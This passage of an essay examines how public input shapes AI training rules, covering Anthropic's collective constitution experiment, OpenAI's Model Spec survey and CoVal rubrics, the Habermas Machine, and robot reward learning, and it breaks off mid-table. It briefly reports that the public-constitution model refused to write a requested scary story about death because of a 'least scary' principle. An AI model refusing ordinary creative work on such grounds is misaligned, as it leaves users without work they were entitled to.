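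The best evidence that participants contributed something new is a principle favouring responses that are understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. It is based on three submitted statements, and nothing in Anthropic's list matches it closely. Anthropic's list did more, however, for people from non-Western or poorer cultures, who had no vote. It has four principles about not offending them. The public list has no principle about respecting non-Western perspectives, although a seed statement proposed one.

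The team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. An AI grader used the written principles to compare pairs of responses, while the helpfulness data still came from human annotators. The public therefore had no influence over the judgements that would have favoured answer A.

| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
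| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people (Elo) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people (Elo) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

Elo scores come from people's choices between two models, and a gap of 22 points means the higher-scoring model wins about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just significant. They label the score "harmfulness" in their table but "harmlessness" in the text, so it isn't clear which model did better. Anthropic had earlier reported no significant difference.

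The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The researchers suggest that the principle about disability may explain the large drop in disability bias. That is plausible, but bias about physical appearance also fell sharply, and no public principle mentions appearance.

Voting without discussion can miss problems with a statement. The public list includes "Choose the response that is least scary." When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model declined and the standard model wrote one. Few people who voted for a less scary AI probably meant to forbid scary stories, and a participant could have pointed out the problem if Polis had let people reply to statements. Huang and colleagues say that discussion and examples of model behavior might have produced more considered principles.

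The researchers picked such prompts to bring out differences, and they had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and testing constitutions, notes that nobody had yet studied how closely a model follows a specific principle. An objector whose statement passed every stage still couldn't be sure the statement had changed the chatbot.

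### Polis and its relatives since then

Work from 2025 and 2026 uses parts of the method. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) reports a search for statements that both Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could support. One of its tests takes the lowest level of agreement among several demographic groups that the researchers define beforehand. A developer using such a test could make autistic people one of the groups. Autistic people could then block a rule without the software having to discover them as a group, but they still couldn't get a rule adopted without the other groups' support.

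At a conference in Oxford, 61 people used Polis to vote on 20 statements about AI and community care. Civic AI Conference's *Community Voices on AI* (2026) reports that 97% agreed that people should always be able to reach a real person when dealing with government services. The results for the three opinion groups are rough because there were only 551 votes in total, or about nine per group on each statement.

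Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, questions whether Polis finds consensus. The leader of a Dutch civic association told her that his organisation gave up on Polis after one trial because it saw no connection between the statements the software presented as consensus. He thinks consensus requires discussion in person. Connor argues that Polis turns consensus from something people reach by talking into a pattern a computer finds in their votes. Small and colleagues would reply that the software discourages trolling and can handle far more people than a meeting can. Both points are fair, but a thousand people can separately agree that an AI should be kind without answering anyone's objection.

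### Judging which value is wiser

Around the time of Anthropic's 2023 experiment, a project funded by OpenAI asked people for the reasons behind their answers. *OpenAI x DFT*, published under the name meaningalignment, presented the first "moral graph", which drew on 500 Americans chosen to match the population in age, sex and politics. Each participant read a difficult message to ChatGPT, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and told a chatbot how ChatGPT should respond. The chatbot asked about personal experiences and role models to find the value behind the answer, then summarised that value on a card, which the participant could edit until satisfied.

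Participants then read short AI-written stories about someone who used to act on one value and now acts on another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. If most said yes and few disagreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. Of the 71 possible arrows with enough votes, they dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction.

In one case, about a parent having trouble with a child, participants broadly agreed that encouraging the child's curiosity and understanding what the child cares about was wiser than simply instilling discipline. This is close to the objector's point about the flapping. She could also have corrected her card if the chatbot had misstated her view.

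The stories may partly explain the high level of agreement. In the parenting story, the person now realises that curiosity covers everything she needs, which makes it hard to answer that she has become less wise. Participants who disagreed could only vote against the arrow and could not reply to whoever had proposed the value. The group had not yet trained a model on the graph, and acknowledged that satisfaction would probably fall once the results had consequences.

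### A panel convened by the company it advises

Both projects invited people to advise on terms the organisers had set. In *Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy*, Böker objects to this kind of arrangement in politics, focusing on "mini-publics", small representative groups convened to deliberate on an issue. In her view, authority is legitimate only as long as citizens can keep demanding that those who hold it justify themselves. Organisers can make a panel balanced and polite, but a critical attitude towards authority can't be designed, and a panel that is useful to the authorities may push such criticism aside.

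Much of what Böker writes about governments also applies here. Anthropic's participants could tell the company how its chatbot should behave, but the process gave them no way to ask why the company should decide. The company could then point to the public's approval. The team also told participants on the website that it would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior", but Anthropic later described the result as an experiment and said that Claude relied on a constitution curated by Anthropic employees.

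Coyne's work on annotation suggests a reply, because it points out that an organisation can hand over some of its authority and then not interfere, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. Who convened a panel would then matter less than whether the convener had agreed to accept its decisions. Anthropic took a small step in that direction by leaving moderation to the Collective Intelligence Project. But it did not commit in advance to using the public's constitution for Claude, so the reply defends a better process that Anthropic could have run, rather than the one it did run.

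Publication is a stronger defence. Anthropic and its partner released the statements, votes and code, with a list of their own doubtful decisions. Outsiders can check what the moderators removed, or see which statements a different cut-off would have let in. Böker wants citizens outside the panel to scrutinise authority, and the released material helps them do so.

### The five questions

1. Can the objector state a reason? Barely. Polis limits a statement to 140 characters, and the organisers asked for rules rather than reasons. The moral graph's chatbot asks for the reason directly.

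2. Does anyone read it as an objection? Moderators read it to decide whether it belongs, and other participants read it as one more proposal. Nobody can tell that it was a reply to "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible."

3. What may it change? It can add an option for everyone who votes later, and it can become part of the rule if nearly everyone agrees. It can't change the question or the cut-off.

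4. Does the objector get an answer? Nobody writes back. She could look up her statement's votes in the published data, but 25% "unsure" wouldn't tell her what people had doubts about.

5. Does anyone revisit earlier judgements? People who finished before she submitted her statement never voted on it. The AI grader's comparisons are easier to redo, since the developer can run them again with a new principle. Anthropic says it was probably a mistake to use the same prompts for both constitutions, because some public principles had little bearing on them. If none of the prompts asks how to stop a harmless habit, her principle would have nothing to work on.

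## OpenAI's public survey on its Model Spec and the CoVal rubrics

Anthropic tested the public's constitution on an experimental model and kept its own for Claude. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's products should behave, and in 2025 the company revised it partly in response to a survey of about 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains how participants' rankings and reasons became proposals for new wording, and why some proposals failed.

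### What the participants did

Participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third of participants in the United States, and had to be able to read English. They didn't read the Model Spec. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, with four answers to each prompt. The researchers had a model write three of the answers to reflect different opinions about the ideal reply, and took the fourth from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Participants ranked the four answers and explained their ranking, in their native language if they preferred. They also scored prepared criteria for a good answer and could write their own.

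If the flapping prompt had been in the survey, the objector could have explained what was wrong with A and B and written a criterion about it. One of the four answers might have left the flapping alone, since the researchers wanted a range of opinions.

Participants couldn't raise subjects themselves, because OpenAI chose the prompts in advance. It based them on 12 parts of the Spec that it thought people might dispute, including fairness, political persuasion and erotica. Participants could reveal a missing rule in the Spec only if answering one of these prompts happened to require it.

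### Comparing people with the rules

To compare participants' preferences with the Spec, the researchers built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers) instructed to rank the same four answers according to the Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Four answers make six pairs, so if OpenAI counted pairs, the ranker and a typical participant ordered about five of the six the same way, compared with three expected by chance. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Participants and the ranker differed on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

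An 80% average can hide a group of people the rules suit badly. If nine-tenths of participants agreed with the ranker 85% of the time and the rest agreed only 35% of the time, the average would still be 80%.

The figure also depends on more than the Spec. OpenAI points out that the rules leave room for interpretation and that the ranker had already been trained on human preference data. That training may partly explain why its rankings matched those of participants. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would test this. If its rankings still matched 78% of the time, for example, the 80% figure would be weak evidence about the rules.

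### Two routes to a proposed rule

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In the automated one, a reasoning model examined cases where participants ranked answers differently from the ranker, along with the participants' reasons, and proposed changes to the Spec. The ranker then ranked the same answers again under each changed version, and the procedure selected the changes that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The proposals were much the same whether the model received conversations in large batches or one at a time.

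This test favours rules that most participants already agree with. Suppose answer C leaves the flapping alone, and seven people out of ten rank A above C, as does the ranker. If a new rule about harmless habits made the ranker put C above A, its agreement with people on that pair would fall from 70% to 30%. The procedure would reject the rule however good the objector's reason was. If all four answers were based on the assumption that the flapping must stop, the rule might not change the ranking at all, and the procedure would have no grounds for selecting it.

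In the other method, a researcher reviewed participants' preferences as a whole and proposed changes. A reasoning model then judged whether participants' written reasons supported, contradicted or didn't address the idea behind each change. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. The objector would have the best chance with this method, because a researcher might see that her comment was about the rule.

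OpenAI warns that this method will work less well with more participants, but it seems manageable at this size. The survey produced roughly 16,000 rankings with explanations, which one person could read in about seven weeks at a minute each.

With both methods, the researchers looked for widely shared preferences and left disagreements among participants for later work. This is understandable when writing one set of defaults for everybody, but it means an objection from one person in ten would probably not have become a proposal.

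### What OpenAI adopted and rejected

The researchers divided proposals into clarifications and changes of principle. A proposal was a clarification if participants wanted what the Spec already intended but had worded ambiguously. Staff then reviewed the proposals alongside planned product changes, safety policy and risks that the survey couldn't reveal. The Spec gives its rules different levels of authority, and proposals to change the rules with the most authority were the least likely to succeed.

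OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the survey, gives the wording of an adopted change on political content and describes two proposals that failed. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account. The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) shows what happened to the change and both proposals.

| Proposal | Decision and reason | Rule in October 2025 |
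|---|---|---|
| Make clear that persuasive political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic or politician | Adopted as a clarification | Contains the new wording |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale | Still forbids targeted manipulation and tailored persuasion |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred. OpenAI already favoured the idea but wanted more work on safeguards | Still restricts erotica, with a note that OpenAI is exploring ways to allow it |

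OpenAI quickly added the political change to the Spec. It published the survey on 27 August 2025, and its *Model Release Notes* record a 12 September update that included several improvements based on the survey.

The survey may also have led to a new example about pseudoscience. In the October version, a user asks for a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people is harmful, and the model is supposed to write it. The section on hateful content in the April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had no such example. Participants and the ranker disagreed about criticism of pseudoscience, among other topics, but the release notes don't connect the example with the survey.

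OpenAI had a fair reason for overruling participants on tailored political content. The participants judged single answers, and someone who likes a letter written for one undecided voter may not want a campaign to send a million letters like it. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* also prohibit campaigns from producing individualised messages for distribution, even if a person reviews each one first.

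The October Spec covers a more sympathetic case where a father of two daughters asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model may offer information relevant to his interests and general arguments for the other side, but it may not tailor persuasion to him. OpenAI explains that otherwise anybody could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. Participants who wanted tailored content can at least dispute that reason, for example by arguing that the rule matters less for a single conversation than for mass mailings.

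### How the Spec changes at other times

Besides surveys, OpenAI revises the Spec in response to public criticism, problems found in testing, new safety policies and new products. According to OpenAI, any employee may comment on the Spec or propose a change, and staff from many departments approve the final text. A member of the public who dislikes a rule has to persuade someone inside the company to argue for changing it.

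A revision to the Spec may not affect the chatbot immediately. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe the behaviour it wants within the next three months, and training can lag behind or accidentally produce different behaviour.

In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. The change might help the objector, because the parent's request assumes that the flapping must stop. But the release notes don't attribute it to public input, so she might get roughly what she wanted without anyone at OpenAI considering her reason.

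### Nobody checked the proposals with participants

OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may be wrong. For example, a researcher might have turned the objector's comment into a rule about speaking respectfully of disabled people, and a model could then have judged that her explanation supported this rule. If asked, she could have said in one sentence that she objected to instructions for stopping the flapping, however respectfully they were worded.

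Asking her would probably have been practical. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions earlier pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI also brought back 685 of the survey's participants for a later study, in which they ranked new answers. Even a form with three choices ("yes, that's what I meant", "partly" and "no") would have caught some misunderstandings, though OpenAI would still have had to read the corrections.

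### Turning criteria into scores

The later study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), built a rubric for each prompt from the criteria that participants had scored and written, then tested the rubrics. Many of these criteria came from people, unlike the clauses that an AI model rewrote for other AI judges.

For each prompt, participants rated six prepared criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria, but other participants never saw or rated these. On Polis, by contrast, other people would have voted on an objector's statement.

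Language models then removed criteria that were unclear, contradictory, irrelevant or too subjective to apply. This left around 15,000 criteria across 986 prompts. Each prompt had an average of 15.4 criteria, from about 17 participants. If everyone saw the same six prepared criteria for a prompt and all six were kept, about 60% of the criteria on a typical rubric were rated by only one person.

The researchers released two versions. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, including those that contradict one another. To score an answer, it adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets, and divides by the highest achievable total. Each weight is

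$$w = \bar r \, n^{1/4},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average rating and $n$ is the number of people who gave one. Because of the fourth root, a criterion with 16 raters has only twice the weight of one with a single rater and the same average. Suppose 17 people had reviewed the flapping prompt, and its rubric had just these four criteria:

| Criterion | Raters | Average rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
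| Gives practical methods | 17 | 6 | 12.2 |
| Explains the methods clearly | 17 | 5 | 10.2 |
| Is kind to the parent | 17 | 5 | 10.2 |
| Asks whether the flapping needs to stop (written by the objector) | 1 | 10 | 10.0 |

Answer A meets the first three criteria but not the objector's, so adding the objector's criterion lowers its score from 100% to 76%. Answer C's score rises from 31% to 47%. It is kind and includes a question about what the flapping does for the boy, but it gives no methods. An answer that met all four criteria would now score highest.

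One person can therefore affect the score much more by writing a criterion than by rating a prepared one. If the other sixteen participants gave "gives practical methods" a 7 and she gave it −10, the average would be 6. Her rating would lower that criterion's weight by 1.8 points, from 14 to 12.2, while her own criterion would add 10. She also has an incentive to rate her own criterion 10 even if she cares about it only moderately.

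### What happens to conflicting criteria

CoVal-core is shorter and more coherent. The researchers used language models and some human review to rewrite negative criteria as positive ones and merge overlapping ones. For each prompt, they then selected up to four criteria that had high average ratings and didn't conflict with each other. About 95% of prompts have four criteria, and each criterion now counts equally.

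A criterion from one person could make it into the rubrics. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, the full rubric includes a roughly worded negative item about hinting that poorer people are lazy. The item reads like something a participant wrote, and the core rubric has a tidier version of it. Hitzig and colleagues nevertheless warn that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among participants.

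Criteria that conflict with more popular ones tend to disappear from the core rubrics. One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Its full rubric has one criterion for leaving out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another for including the relevant Islamic context. Neither is in the core version. A third criterion, for pointing out patriarchal power dynamics and drawbacks for women, was merged into one that only requires the model to mention how polygyny affects gender equality. An answer could meet this by claiming that polygyny benefits women.

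The objector's criterion would face the same risk. She might have written, "Don't give methods for stopping the flapping unless it hurts him," which CoVal-core would probably omit because it conflicts with the popular criterion about practical methods. "Mention that flapping may be harmless" would have a better chance because it is compatible with giving methods, but it is a weaker demand. Nobody would have told her that her wording could decide whether CoVal-core kept her criterion.

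The selection doesn't always remove conflicts between criteria. In one example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One core criterion is that the model should not express personal opinions. Another is that it should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, which many people would call an opinion.

### Predicting new rankings

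To test the rubrics, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 297 new people in addition to the 685 who returned. They used 140 of the prompts, with three answers to each: the original answer that participants had liked best, a version rewritten to meet more of the rubric, and a version rewritten to be more helpful and clear without using the rubric.

When two answers had different CoVal scores, people preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking better. CoVal-full put 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd, and CoVal-core put 76%. Combined rankings are easier to predict because they average out individual differences. If people split seven to three on a pair, even a perfect forecast of the majority's choice is wrong for three people in ten.

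These results show that the criteria capture something real about people's preferences, but not how much of it concerns values. If both rewrites were simply better than the original and the rubric scored them higher, it would order two of the three pairs correctly even if it put the two rewrites in the wrong order.

On the original answers, CoVal-full matched the crowd on only 61% of pairs and CoVal-core on 58%, even though participants had written many of the criteria after reading those answers. The Model Spec Ranker had agreed with people about 80% of the time in the same survey. The figures may not be directly comparable, but the gap fits the suspicion that the ranker's choices reflected information about people's tastes that nobody had written down.

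CoVal-core drops most of the criteria and predicts the crowd's ranking as well as the full version does. That's a good reason to use the short version for predicting what a crowd will prefer, but it can't justify discarding minority criteria, because recording what only one person noticed does little to improve a score based on the crowd's combined ranking.

### A rule with one more line

An objector who writes a criterion does change a rule, because she adds one more weighted item to the rubric for that prompt. But in Scudder's terms she has influence without uptake, since other participants can't support her criterion or argue against it, and nobody has to consider her reason.

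Her influence is also limited to this prompt. Somebody would have to write the criterion again for it to apply to a request about stopping a girl from humming. Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal mainly as a tool for research and diagnosis, and warn that training a model to raise the score could produce checklist-style answers that satisfy the criteria superficially.

CoVal does make it easier for people outside the survey to dispute a result. In the example about the family's beliefs, GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5 Chat partly because it encouraged the parent to express unconditional love. Someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't promote that as a norm can remove the criterion and see whether GPT-5 Thinking still scores higher. This isn't possible with an ordinary reward model, which gives a single score without separate criteria. A developer could also show each participant's criterion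 to the others and ask for reasons for or against it before deciding its weight.

### The five questions

1. Can the objector state a reason? Yes, in her explanation of the ranking. A CoVal criterion tells the model what to do and usually leaves out why.

2. Does anyone read it as an objection? The researcher who proposed changes by hand might have. The automated method used explanations to find changes that would improve agreement, and CoVal's classifiers checked only whether a criterion was usable.

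3. What may it change? Through the survey, it could change the Spec if enough participants shared the view and OpenAI's reviewers approved. Through CoVal, it can change the rubric for one prompt. It can't change which prompts people see.

4. Does the objector get an answer? OpenAI published its reasons for turning down two popular proposals, which is a reasoned answer to the crowd. A participant whose view wasn't widely shared got none.

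5. Does anyone revisit earlier judgements? The ranker judged the answers again under each proposed version of the Spec, but the participants' rankings stayed as they were. OpenAI released the data, so other researchers can weight the criteria differently or restore the ones that CoVal-core left out.

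## The Habermas Machine: group statements rewritten after criticism

The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, drafts a statement of what a small group agrees on, lets each member criticise it, and then redrafts it. Members can therefore say when a draft doesn't match what they meant. OpenAI didn't ask its survey participants whether the proposed rules matched what they had meant. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), describes the system and their experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. They named it after Habermas because, as they read him, people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

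### How the system writes a statement

The researchers asked about British public policy, for example whether to lower the voting age to 16. Suppose five people, including the objector, are instead asked, "Should a chatbot explain how to stop hand flapping when a parent asks?"

| Step | What happens | Counting or uptake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words. | She can give a reason. |
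| 2 | A language model drafts 16 group statements from the opinions. | The model can take up her reason. |
| 3 | A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks one. | Counting, with predicted votes |
| 4 | The system repeats steps 2 and 3 to get several statements. The group ranks these, and the same rule picks a winner. | Counting |
| 5 | Each person privately criticises the winner. | She can object. |
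| 6 | The system drafts new statements from the opinions, the criticisms and the first winner, and again selects by predicted votes. | The model can take up her objection, but then counting decides. |
| 7 | The group ranks the revised statements. | Counting |
| 8 | Each person chooses between the first winner and the revised one. | Counting |

The second model is a Bradley–Terry reward model, but it takes one person's opinion as input and predicts how much that person would agree with a draft, so it scores drafts separately for each member. The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares statements in pairs. Near-copies of a statement don't affect the result, though they can under the Borda count.

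An objection can easily get lost at step 6. Suppose the objector's criticism leads the model to write one draft saying that a chatbot should first ask whether the flapping bothers the boy. If the reward model predicts that the other four would prefer a different draft, hers will probably lose. No one in the group would then see it, so they wouldn't find out if the prediction was wrong.

Several of the same researchers discuss this weakness in a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They warn that the predictions may be less accurate for people who struggle to put their views into words or who write in non-standard English, and suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. They also say that the original system ruled out exact duplicates among the drafts but did nothing else to make them varied.

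### What the experiments found

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and picking one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators had some training and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority view.

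The mediators weren't professionals, and this experiment had no criticism step. Three other experiments, with 1,692 people in total, included that step, and participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time.

Participants might have liked the revised version just because they had worked on it. Tessler and colleagues tested this with another 245 people, who all wrote criticisms and then ranked revised statements. Some of these statements came from a system that had received the criticisms, and others from a system that hadn't. People preferred the statements from the system that had received them, which is good evidence that the content of the criticisms mattered. But the test pooled everyone's criticisms, so it can't show whether the system used the dissenters' criticisms in particular.

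Groups also became less divided. The difference between the percentage of members on one side of an issue and the percentage on the other rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves this figure by 40 points, so an eight-point rise equals roughly one person switching in every five group discussions. In the first of the three experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

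Another 372 people rated one another's written opinions instead of group statements, and their groups became no less divided. They didn't discuss anything, so the comparison doesn't show that the machine does better than a conversation. When human mediators wrote the winning statement, opinions seemed to converge similarly. The researchers therefore suggest that private mediation may bring opinions together whether a person or a machine does it. They found a similar rise in agreement among 200 people chosen to represent the UK population.

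### Measuring the minority's weight

An earlier experiment tested whether a statement depends on each member's contribution. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, had a model write consensus statements from the opinions of only some group members, without telling the others they had been left out. The excluded members were more likely to dissent. Since they didn't know about the exclusion, the statements must have reflected something about the opinions used to write them, though that could have been people's positions rather than their reasons.

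Tessler and colleagues instead measured how close each statement came to the minority's position. They used a program that turns a text into 768 numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. For each question, they encoded one sentence that agreed with the proposal and one that disagreed, and used the line between them as a scale. They placed every opinion and every group statement on this scale, then estimated what mixture of majority and minority opinions best matched the statement. Put simply,

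$$s = (1-w)\,M + w\,m,$$

where $s$ is the statement's position, $M$ is the majority's average position, $m$ is the minority's, and $w$ is the minority's weight.

The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its weight in the first statements was also 0.29. In the revised statements its weight was 0.36, so the revision moved the statement toward the minority by 7% of the distance between the two sides. This change is small but probably not due to chance, since 0.36 is more than two standard errors above proportional weight.

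The weight measures how closely the statement matches the minority's original *opinions*. The researchers infer, plausibly, that the minority's criticisms caused the change, but the weight can't show whether anyone's reason was considered. Suppose two of the five people answer no to the question about flapping. The objector does so because flapping may be harmless, and the other because a chatbot isn't a doctor. A revised statement that tells parents to see a specialist would move towards "no" and raise the minority's weight, even if it left out the objector's reason. Adding "some of us disagree" might also raise the weight.

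The measure is even less useful if she objects to the question. "Why are we discussing how to stop it?" is neither a yes nor a no, so the scale wouldn't capture most of what she means. In the follow-up, Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect, because common ground often involves a new way of framing the issue.

People's own opinions, meanwhile, moved more often towards the majority. The majority grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in 20–26%. The group statement might therefore include a dissenter's point even as fewer people in the group agree with it.

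A more direct test would be to ask each critic whether the revised statement dealt with her point. The researchers could also adapt Bakker and colleagues' experiment by leaving out one person's criticism and checking whether she likes the revised statement less.

### Criticisms and replies

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that participants had no say over the questions. The researchers wrote 175 examples, had a language model generate 10,000 questions from them, and kept about 5,500. A participant could use her criticism to say that the question was bad, but the group would still have to vote on answers to it. Palomo Hernández grants that a group could choose its own topics, so this is easy to fix. His complaint that participants can't challenge the procedure itself would be harder to address.

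He also objects that participants never address one another. The follow-up accepts that people may miss out on trust and empathy, but points out that they may speak more freely in private. In surveys, participants mostly felt that they had influenced the result, and almost never felt pressured to adopt a view. The objector might prefer not to argue with four confident strangers, but those four see only what the model keeps of her reason, in the model's words.

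He also complains that the system treats agreement as the only successful outcome. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar argument by Volpe, that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in deliberation. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can describe what the group disagrees about, and that people remain free to reject it. The first point is fair, but a ranking always produces a winner, so in the experiments someone who disliked every statement could only rate them all badly.

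The process also ends with a vote. This seems right to defenders of counting, since otherwise the model would decide which criticisms deserved to succeed. But the experiments allowed only one round of criticism. If the revision misread an objector's criticism, she could vote against the revision but not explain the mistake. According to the follow-up, more rounds are possible.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that rankings can't tell us whether participants reasoned their way to common ground or the model just found wording they could all accept. He suggests using the Deliberative Reason Index, which checks whether people who agree on a policy also agree on the considerations behind it:

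$$\text{DRI} = 1 - 2 \times \text{average of } |\rho_C - \rho_P|.$$

For each pair of people, $\rho_C$ is the correlation between their ratings of the considerations and $\rho_P$ is the correlation between their rankings of the policies. Two people who rank the policies similarly ($\rho_P = 0.8$) but rate the considerations much less alike ($\rho_C = 0.2$) score −0.2. If discussion raises $\rho_C$ to 0.7, their score rises to 0.8. The index would be a useful addition, but it describes the whole group and couldn't show what happened to one person's objection. Flechtner's evidence comes mostly from groups of AI agents, so it doesn't show how people using the Habermas Machine would score.

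### Larger groups and later systems

The experiments used groups of about five. For 1,000 people, the follow-up suggests 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten results into one. Participants could inspect the statements at each level, but an objection raised at one table would have to be kept through three rounds of selection to reach the final statement.

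Minorities in large groups may be underrepresented. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well language models summarised 1,000 opinions from people in the United States, who also said whether they thought their view was a minority one. Every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. Nobody had criticised these summaries, so the finding doesn't contradict the 0.36, but it suggests that results from groups of five may not carry over to groups of a thousand.

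Generating more drafts may not help either. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) compared a version of the Habermas Machine with a simpler method that picks the best of several drafts. The simpler method scored better on a measure of fairness to the worst-served member, and the Habermas Machine scored about the same with 50 drafts as with one. But language models did the scoring, and this version replaced the original's model, which was trained on people's rankings, with a different one.

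*Habermolt* (2026) automates more of the process. Each participant has an AI agent that writes candidate statements for her, and the Schulze method picks the winner. The system recounts whenever a participant edits something. This saves people time and lets them intervene at any point, but an objector also depends on her own agent to understand her.

### Using the criticism step on training rules

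In these experiments, the Habermas Machine wrote statements for groups but did not change any annotator guidelines or chatbot training. To use it for either purpose, a developer could ask a group what a helpful answer should do when a parent wants to stop a child's harmless habit. The first statement might say that the answer should do what the parent asks, clearly and kindly. After the objector criticises this, the revised statement might say that the answer should give practical methods and mention that the habit may be harmless.

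She had wanted the chatbot to ask before giving any methods, so the developer should let her say that the revision is too weak. The developer should also tell her why her stronger version failed, which the Habermas Machine doesn't do. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine doesn't inform participants either, so the group would also need information about stimming. The group should include autistic adults as well as parents.

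A statement that people like may still be a poor rule, so annotators should try out each draft before the group criticises it. The reward model would need new training data, since it learned to predict reactions to political statements. Most importantly, the developer would have to commit in advance to adopting the resulting rule or explaining why it won't, and then have annotators rejudge the earlier comparisons that the new rule affects.

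### The five questions

1. Can the objector state a reason? Yes, first in her opinion and again in her criticism of the winning statement.

2. Does anyone read it as an objection? A language model processes it as a criticism of the statement, but no other participant reads it.

3. What may it change? It can change the statements that the group votes on. It can't change the question or the voting procedure.

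4. Does the objector get an answer? She sees the revised statement and can check whether it reflects her point, but nobody explains why it does or doesn't.

5. Does anyone revisit earlier judgements? Yes. The same people vote on the revised statements and then compare the new winner with the old one. They can't criticise the new one.

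## Robots that meet a correction their objective cannot explain

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments could write what was wrong with a draft, but somebody who pushes a robot arm aside while it carries a cup gives no reason, so the robot's software has to infer one. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues studied pushes made for a reason the software couldn't represent.

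The robot's objective gives every possible path a cost, and the robot takes the path with the lowest total cost. Designers build the objective from features, which are measurable aspects of a path such as the cup's height above the table or its distance from a laptop. Each feature has a weight. When a person pushes the arm, the software adjusts the weights, so it can learn that she cares more about keeping the cup away from the laptop than about speed. It can't learn that she cares about something no feature measures.

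A robot's hypothesis space is the set of objectives its software can represent. It is misspecified if it doesn't include what the person wants. A longer list of features makes misspecification less likely but can't rule it out. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, point out that any finite list leaves out some of the things people could want, even if a neural network combines the features.

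### A push away from the body

In the 2018 example, a person pushes the arm because it is too close to her body. Distance from people isn't on the list. But her push also lowers the cup slightly, and height above the table is on the list. An ordinary learner updates the weight on height, $\theta$, like this:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \alpha\,(\Phi_{\text{after}} - \Phi_{\text{before}}).$$

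Here $\Phi$ is the path's total height, measured before and after the push, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the robot learns. If the push reduces the total from 10 to 8 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.2. The robot then carries the cup lower, but possibly just as close to her as before.

Preference training can misread the objector's vote for B in the same way, as a liking for B's warmth.

### Estimating confidence

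The software assumes that people tend to make pushes that serve their objective well:

$$P(\text{push} \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta\, C_\theta(\text{push})}}{\sum_{\text{all pushes}} e^{-\beta\, C_\theta}}.$$

The cost $C_\theta$ combines the cost of the resulting path under the weights $\theta$ with the effort of pushing. The confidence parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose low-cost pushes. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this choice model is the Bradley–Terry model, with cost as negative reward.

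Suppose a person could make three pushes, which cost 1, 2 and 3 under some objective. The model gives them these probabilities:

| Cost of the push | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
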